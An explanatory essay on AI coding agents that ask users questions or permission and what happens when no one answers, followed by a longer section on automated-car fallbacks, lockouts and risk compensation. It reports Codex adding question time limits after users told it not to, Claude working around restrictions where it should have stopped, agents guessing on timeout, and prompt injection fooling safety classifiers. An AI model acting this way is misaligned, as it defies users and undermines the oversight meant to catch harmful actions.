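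Thariq wanted to solve a real problem. One user told him about leaving an agent to do a job that should have taken hours, and returning to find that it had stopped at an early question. If this happens ten minutes into an eight-hour overnight job, waiting loses almost the whole night. If the agent proceeded and chose correctly 70 percent of the time, it would produce a usable result on seven nights out of ten, even if a wrong choice made all its work useless. On the other three, the user could throw the work away and be little worse off than if the agent had waited.

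This argument depends on the user being absent and on the work being easy to discard. A 60-second timer runs out whether the user has gone to bed or is still comparing two options. A critical article on nocode.tech says the timer also submitted half-finished answers, and the model filled the gaps with guesses. Requests for permission were exempt from the timer, but some teams had switched those off to let the agent run freely, so questions were the last check they had. The answer to a question that looks like a matter of preference, such as "Should I deploy to the test site or the live one?", may affect thousands of customers.

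OpenAI's Codex had a similar timer. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026), a software vendor's guide, explains that a question can have an optional time limit, after which the application may choose an answer. At the end of July, users still had no setting to turn this off. When Codex requests permission, however, it pauses until it gets a response, according to OpenAI.

Mercer recommends telling the agent before a long job which choices it may make alone. If the user is unavailable, the agent could take the narrowest option for research, but it should stop before making purchases, deleting anything, sending outside messages or changing permissions. This is better than a timer that treats every question alike, because the user decides in advance what the agent does without an answer. If there has to be a timer, it should at least stop once the user starts to answer, as a Cursor user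 suggests in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*. That user also found that the question stayed on the screen after the timeout, but answering it had no effect.

### A half-finished database migration

Pausing before editing a file only delays an agent's work, but pausing halfway through a task can do damage. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's orders into a new database table and will then delete the old one. Partway through, it finds 4,000 orders with no currency recorded and asks the shop's developer whether to treat them as euros or dollars. The developer is at lunch and answers 90 minutes later.

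The agent locked the old table ten seconds before it asked, so that no order could change during the copying. The shop's software tries to make two changes to orders every second. Each change now waits and occupies one of the 100 connections the database allows. Fifty seconds after the lock began, all the connections are in use and the website stops loading. If undoing the copy takes 20 seconds, the agent has to start undoing it within 20 seconds of asking. Almost nobody could read and answer the question by then, so the agent should undo the copy and release the lock straight away.

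If the agent releases the lock but keeps the half-finished copy, the website works again, but the old table keeps changing. By the time the developer answers, the shop has made 10,800 changes, and the new table is missing those made to orders the agent had already copied. If the agent resumed copying and then deleted the old table, it would destroy those changes. Its temporary database password may also have expired after an hour, leaving it unable to finish the job or clean up.

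### Making the wait harmless

The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask earlier. It could have searched the data for missing currencies before it locked or changed anything. Agents can't foresee every question, but that search would have revealed this one.

The agent also needs safe places to stop when questions come up later. It could copy the orders in small batches and release the lock after each one, while the shop's software writes every change to both tables. The copy then stays up to date, and the agent can wait between batches for 90 minutes or a weekend without harm.

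Making each step reversible also helps. The agent could rename the old table and keep it for a month instead of deleting it, so that the shop can switch back if the new table is faulty. Switching back gets harder with time, because the shop has to convert every new order to the old format. Some steps can't be undone, such as emailing customers about the change, so they should come last and only after an explicit answer.

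Much of the job doesn't depend on the answer, so the agent could set aside the 4,000 problem orders, copy the rest, and test the new table. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a later version of Codex in which users can leave a question open, return to the main input line, and come back to the question later. For unattended jobs, developers can remove the question tool. That prevents a stall, but it also takes away the agent's normal way of asking for information it needs.

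Copes advises checking a late approval to confirm that the approver has the right to decide, that the job is still waiting, and that nobody has already used the approval. AWS's workflow service issues a new token if a request times out, which helps prevent an old answer from releasing a new request. A developer who allows one deletion has not necessarily agreed to a later one. AWS also recommends limiting standing permissions to a specific command or resource and making them revocable.

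A valid approval may still rest on old information. OpenClaw, an agent that can ask its user to sign in to a website, must check the site again after the user says they are ready, because the user's message doesn't prove that the sign-in worked. Programs that use Cloudflare's method of replaying completed calls from a log also need to check for changes. The method prevents a program from sending the same email twice, but a program that counted orders before the pause will probably get the same count from the log two days later.

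If the agent asked again every time the data changed, a busy shop would never get its migration approved. The developer could instead approve the deletion on a condition the agent can check, such as that both tables contain the same orders at the moment of deletion, so the approval would be useful however late it arrived.

Some of these rules exist only as written instructions to the model. OpenClaw also instructs its agent not to make the opposite mistake of inventing an approval for work the user has already authorized. Such instructions are easy to add but unreliable. Mercer notes that Codex still set time limits on questions after some users told it not to, so the guide adds a small script that removes the limit from each question. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had mostly worked around restrictions in cases where it should have stopped. These are good reasons to follow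 El Bruno's rule that the application, not the language model, should decide how long to wait and what silence means.

### How carefully people answer

Waiting for a person makes sense only if the person's answer improves the decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless because, as Anthropic points out, most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

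A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Hyrax summarizes Anthropic's results:

| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automatic classifier | 937 | 89% |

People stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. If human and automatic errors were unrelated, a person who reviewed everything the classifier let through would stop only about 16 of the remaining 116 dangerous commands.

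Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and Hyrax concludes that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests by reflex. A plan also contains more decisions to disagree with, so the rejection rates for plans and individual requests aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference is large enough to favor asking important questions at the planning stage, when pausing is also safest.

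People become less likely to approve each step as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rises to more than 40 percent by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, because they have moved from giving permission to watching for trouble. Automatic approval amounts to proceeding on timeout with a timeout of zero, and it works only while someone is watching and can object before the damage is done.

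Much less evidence exists on whether agents ask at the right moments. Digital Watch reports that Claude pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. That suggests some caution, but an agent could ask many trivial questions and still miss an important one. A better measure would compare the agent's questions with the points where users later had to correct its work.

OpenAI has published an example of how an automatic reviewer can reduce requests for human approval. Out of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work without asking permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask. That left three requests for people to read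 instead of 720, which makes it much easier to read each one carefully. OpenAI calls the figures illustrative, and they don't include how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

Anthropic made its automatic review mode the default for several paid plans in August 2026. It reports that among business customers, users of this mode submit about 25 percent more code changes for review. Those users may have been more productive already, so the mode probably accounts for only part of the difference.

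Willison, an independent programmer, agrees that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that the classifier still misses 11 percent of dangerous actions. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. AWS warns that such text could also cause a language model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk, so it recommends fixed rules for deciding which actions need human review. Its baseline lets an agent read data freely, requires one reviewer for minor changes, and sets stricter approval for payments, deletions and outside messages. If no reviewer responds to a risky request in time, AWS recommends a safe fallback, usually blocking the action.

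## Whether reliable fallbacks lead people to ignore requests

A safe fallback protects people when a request goes unanswered, but it also gives them less reason to answer. If a car has always stopped safely by itself, a driver enjoying a film may let it stop again. A better fallback could then lead to more unanswered requests, and other road users would have to deal with the stopped cars.

This worry applies only to people who are able to answer, not to a driver who has collapsed.

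### When answering is worth the effort

A simple model compares the effort of answering with what the person expects to lose by not answering. The person answers if:

k < (1 − q) × L + P

Here k is the effort of answering, q is the probability that the fallback works, L is the person's own loss if it fails, and P is any penalty for not answering. Suppose a driver would lose 1,000 units in a crash, putting down a phone and taking over takes 5 units of effort, and there is no penalty. Without a fallback, a driver who ignores the request loses 1,000. If the fallback works 95 percent of the time, the expected loss is 50, so answering is still clearly worthwhile. At 99.9 percent, the expected loss is only 1, and the driver has no selfish reason to answer.

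The effect on safety depends on how many people stop answering. Suppose that without a fallback, drivers answer 98 percent of requests and the other 2 percent end in a crash. The table shows what happens with a fallback that works 95 percent of the time.

| Requests answered | Fallback needed, per 100 requests | Crashes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, no fallback available | – | 2.0 |
| 98% | 2 | 0.1 |
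| 70% | 30 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 40 | 2.0 |

An automatic fallback reduces crashes as long as drivers still answer more than 60 percent of requests. If they answer 70 percent, there are a quarter fewer crashes than without a fallback, but vehicles stop automatically 30 times per hundred requests, compared with twice if drivers answered 98 percent.

The table leaves out the harm these stops do to others. If more than about one in 57 of the successful stops caused a crash behind the car, the total at 70 percent would be higher than with no fallback. In *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, Karakaya (2024) had 35 people drive manually in a simulator near automated cars that met an obstacle. They coped best when the automated car stopped on the shoulder and worst when it stopped in its lane.

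### Risk compensation

Risk compensation is the idea that people take more risks when they feel better protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the safety equipment required in American cars had not reduced road deaths, because drivers drove less carefully in response. He found some evidence that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did, which resembles the worry about fallbacks that shift the danger to others.

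The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of risk homeostasis. As Karakaya summarizes it, drivers constantly adjust their behavior to keep the risk they perceive at a target level, and the resulting accident rate eventually changes their perception. In the example above, full compensation would lower the answer rate to 60 percent, where the fallback no longer reduces crashes. A fall to 70 percent would cancel about three-quarters of the reduction the fallback could have achieved.

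People rarely seem to compensate fully for a safety measure. Drivers with anti-lock brakes have followed the car in front more closely, for example, but compensation usually offsets only a small part of a measure's benefit. Wilde's theory is also hard to test, because nobody can observe a driver's target level of risk directly. Compensation is especially doubtful if people rarely notice the protection, and drivers may go years without needing an automatic stop, whereas they use their brakes every day.

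Other theories predict a weaker response to fallbacks. Näätänen and Summala argued that drivers keep a safety margin and usually perceive no risk. If so, a better fallback gives them little to compensate for. In Fuller's model, drivers respond to how difficult a task feels. Whether they answer a request might then depend more on heavy traffic or a phone in the hand than on how reliable the fallback is.

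### Experiments with automatic stops

In the most direct test, *To Explore driver's behavioral adaptations in providing information about minimal risk maneuver* (2021), Ichinose, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Tsukuba in Japan told some drivers but not others that their car could stop by itself. They found no significant difference in behavior between the groups, although some individuals may have adapted.

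Karakaya describes a 2022 experiment by the same group, in which drivers had ten seconds to take over before a construction site. All 28 did so in time, but three of the 14 who knew about the automatic stop crashed, compared with one of the 14 who didn't. The Tsukuba researchers suggest that the informed drivers were less ready, mentally and physically. With only four crashes, that is far from certain. If the information had made no difference, at least three of the four crashes would still have fallen in the informed group by chance about 30 percent of the time.

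The experiment is better evidence against a sudden, large drop in how often drivers respond. All 14 drivers who knew about the fallback took over. If that knowledge had reduced the response rate to 70 percent, the chance of this result would have been less than 1 percent. However, the car had announced the takeover twice beforehand, and a short simulator session can't show what drivers do after months of safe stops.

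In Karakaya's own simulator experiments, people took over even though nobody had asked them to. The car announced that it would stop for an obstacle, which it could do safely without help. In one experiment, 64 percent of 56 participants intervened in at least one of two stops, and in another, 73 percent of 36 did. Most of those who intervened wanted to overtake the obstacle, and some hit other cars while changing lanes. For these new users, unnecessary interventions were a more immediate problem than ignored requests.

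Their behavior also shows that the simple model leaves something out. A successful stop still delays the driver, which is a reason to take over. If D is this inconvenience, the driver answers when:

k < (1 − q) × L + q × D + P

A stop can also change how much people trust the car. Cortez, Large and Burnett (2021), in *What Just Happened?*, had 16 people play a game on a tablet until the car declared them inattentive and pulled onto the hard shoulder. They had not known it could do this, and the controls did not work during the maneuver. Some felt angry or surprised and wanted control back, while others trusted the car more because it had stepped in when their attention lapsed. Annoyance might make a driver more likely to answer the next request, and trust might make a driver more likely to ignore it. Each person experienced only one stop, so we can't tell from the interviews which effect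 is stronger.

Unnecessary requests could also teach people to ignore the real ones. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, gave some drivers a takeover request with no apparent reason and gave others a request with an explanation. Afterwards, both groups spent about the same share of their time watching traffic. This is mildly reassuring, but daily false alarms could affect drivers very differently from a single one.

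### A month with Autopilot

The best field evidence comes from Level 2 cars, which remind drivers to pay attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used such a system as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. When Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, did not detect a hand on the wheel, it first showed a silent reminder. If the driver didn't react, it added sounds, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

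| Per 1,000 miles with Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The drivers received more reminders over time but let fewer of them escalate. In both the first and fourth weeks, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back. But by the fourth week, they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder ended. They also spent more of the time around first-stage reminders looking away from the road and doing other things.

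This pattern fits the model. Drivers could ignore the silent reminder for a few seconds without consequence, but they lost Autopilot if they ignored the whole sequence, so they waited and then responded before the penalty. However, they may also have learned what the reminder meant. Every car had the lockout, so the study can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of ordinary practice.

Answering a reminder didn't prove that the driver was paying attention, either. Drivers stopped 554 reminders by turning a dial on the steering wheel and 126 by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. Train drivers, similarly, can cancel warnings by habit without paying attention. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also describes a month-long study of 29 people who drove a Volvo.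 They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the assistance system on than when driving without it.

Only 16 of the 3,858 Autopilot reminders, or 0.4 percent, went unanswered until the lockout. This figure can't be used to estimate how often drivers ignore Level 3 takeover requests, because drivers can answer a reminder by nudging the wheel.

Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that transport specialists rank such misuse among the biggest dangers on the road. The survey measured their concerns, not how often drivers ignore requests. None of these studies tested whether a more reliable fallback makes people answer less often. To test this, researchers would have to give otherwise similar drivers fallbacks of different reliability, let them use the cars for months, and count the missed requests.

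Such a study would need about 590 independent requests in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the share of requests answered from 98 to 95 percent. It would need only about 26 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a drop from 98 to 70 percent.

### Lockouts and suspensions

A lockout gives the driver a reason to answer even if the fallback never fails. IIHS's *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* includes a check for lockouts in Level 2 systems. In the first ratings, which cover much more than lockouts, one of 14 systems was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024).

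The severity of the penalty depends on how long the driver loses use of the system. A lockout for the rest of the trip matters at the start of a two-hour drive but hardly at all five minutes before the end. Regulation 157's lockout is weaker still, because the driver can end it by restarting the engine.

In the Tesla study, lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter misuse, which is plausible but not well established, because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three of the four drivers who experienced a lockout tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds. They may not have understood the message on the screen, and a penalty people don't understand is unlikely to deter them.

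A system can also lock out drivers who think they are complying. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. Autopilot measured turning force, so it might not detect a hand resting on the wheel. Carmakers should make sure that the car can detect a driver's response before they impose longer penalties.

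Suspending the system after repeated misses would target drivers who habitually ignore requests better than punishing every miss. If drivers get 40 requests a month, a careful driver who accidentally misses 2 percent of them would miss about one a month, while a careless driver who ignores 30 percent would miss 12.

| Suspension after | Careful drivers suspended each month | Careless drivers suspended each month |
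|---|---|---|
| 1 miss | 55% | Almost 100% |
| 3 misses | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 5 misses | 0.1% | 99.7% |

If the car waits for the fifth missed request before responding, it spares almost every careful driver and still catches nearly all the careless ones. This calculation assumes that misses are independent. Several misses on one night may instead mean that the driver is ill or exhausted, and in that case the car shouldn't wait for a fifth.

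Any lockout also leaves the driver to steer without help. This may be reasonable for someone who was reading messages, but it is dangerous for someone who keeps falling asleep. A sleepy driver needs to get off the road, so the car should suggest a place to rest as well as withdraw the automation.

Drivers may accept such penalties more readily than carmakers expect. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, a slim majority of the Autopilot and Super Cruise owners who had experienced a lockout found it irritating. But once told the purpose of lockouts, most survey respondents said they would feel safer with them.

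### Making it easier to answer

Designers can also reduce the effort of answering. Some Level 2 systems switch off whenever the driver steers, while others stay on during small corrections. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that having to reactivate a system repeatedly may discourage people from stepping in. The survey recorded what owners said they would do, and other differences between the cars could explain part of the gap.

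The same reasoning could apply to Level 3 cars. The car could make it easy for a driver who took over promptly to switch the automation back on after the difficult stretch, and could require a longer procedure if the driver missed the request.

A fallback can be inconvenient without being less safe if the inconvenience begins only after the car is out of danger. For example, if the car stops at a rest area and the automation stays unavailable for ten minutes, the driver might count the delay as a loss of 10 units. In the earlier example with a 99.9 percent reliable fallback, this increases the loss for ignoring a request from 1 unit to about 11, which is more than the 5 units of effort. Keeping the car in a traffic lane for those ten minutes would be equally inconvenient for the driver but far more dangerous for everyone else.

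When a software agent pauses for an answer, its work stops, which is inconvenient. But if the agent guesses instead and is usually right, its user has little reason to read the next question. Many users already approve requests without reading them.

A system that needs no answer avoids the problem, but people inside a car may still intervene. Karakaya tested a display that suggested a safe action to drivers during automatic stops. When the left lane was occupied, the display reduced the share of drivers who took over and tried to use that lane from 70 to 21 percent. Even a car that can stop without help should therefore show people what it is doing.

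### Whether drivers should fear the fallback

Keeping the fallback imperfect so that drivers stay afraid of it would put a driver who has fainted in greater danger, since fear can't wake them. Drivers would also see too few failures to learn much from them. If a fallback works 95 percent of the time, a driver who relies on it ten times has a 60 percent chance of never seeing it fail.

In the earlier example, a 95 percent reliable fallback results in 0.1 crashes per hundred requests if drivers answer 98 percent of them. A 99.9 percent reliable fallback results in 0.03, even if drivers answer just 70 percent. The better fallback is therefore safer for the people in the car even if it leads drivers to ignore many more requests.

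The argument is weaker for everyone else on the road, because the number of automatic stops rises from two to 30. If more than about one stop in 400 causes a crash behind the car, the better fallback does more harm overall. A designer can reduce that harm by having the car stop on the shoulder instead of in its lane, and can use a lockout to discourage drivers from causing unnecessary stops.

Carmakers should explain before the first trip that the car will stop if the driver doesn't answer, and that ignoring a request has consequences. Hiding the fallback could also keep drivers afraid, but Cortez and colleagues found that an unexpected stop confused people. A confused driver may try to take the wheel just as the car is changing lanes.
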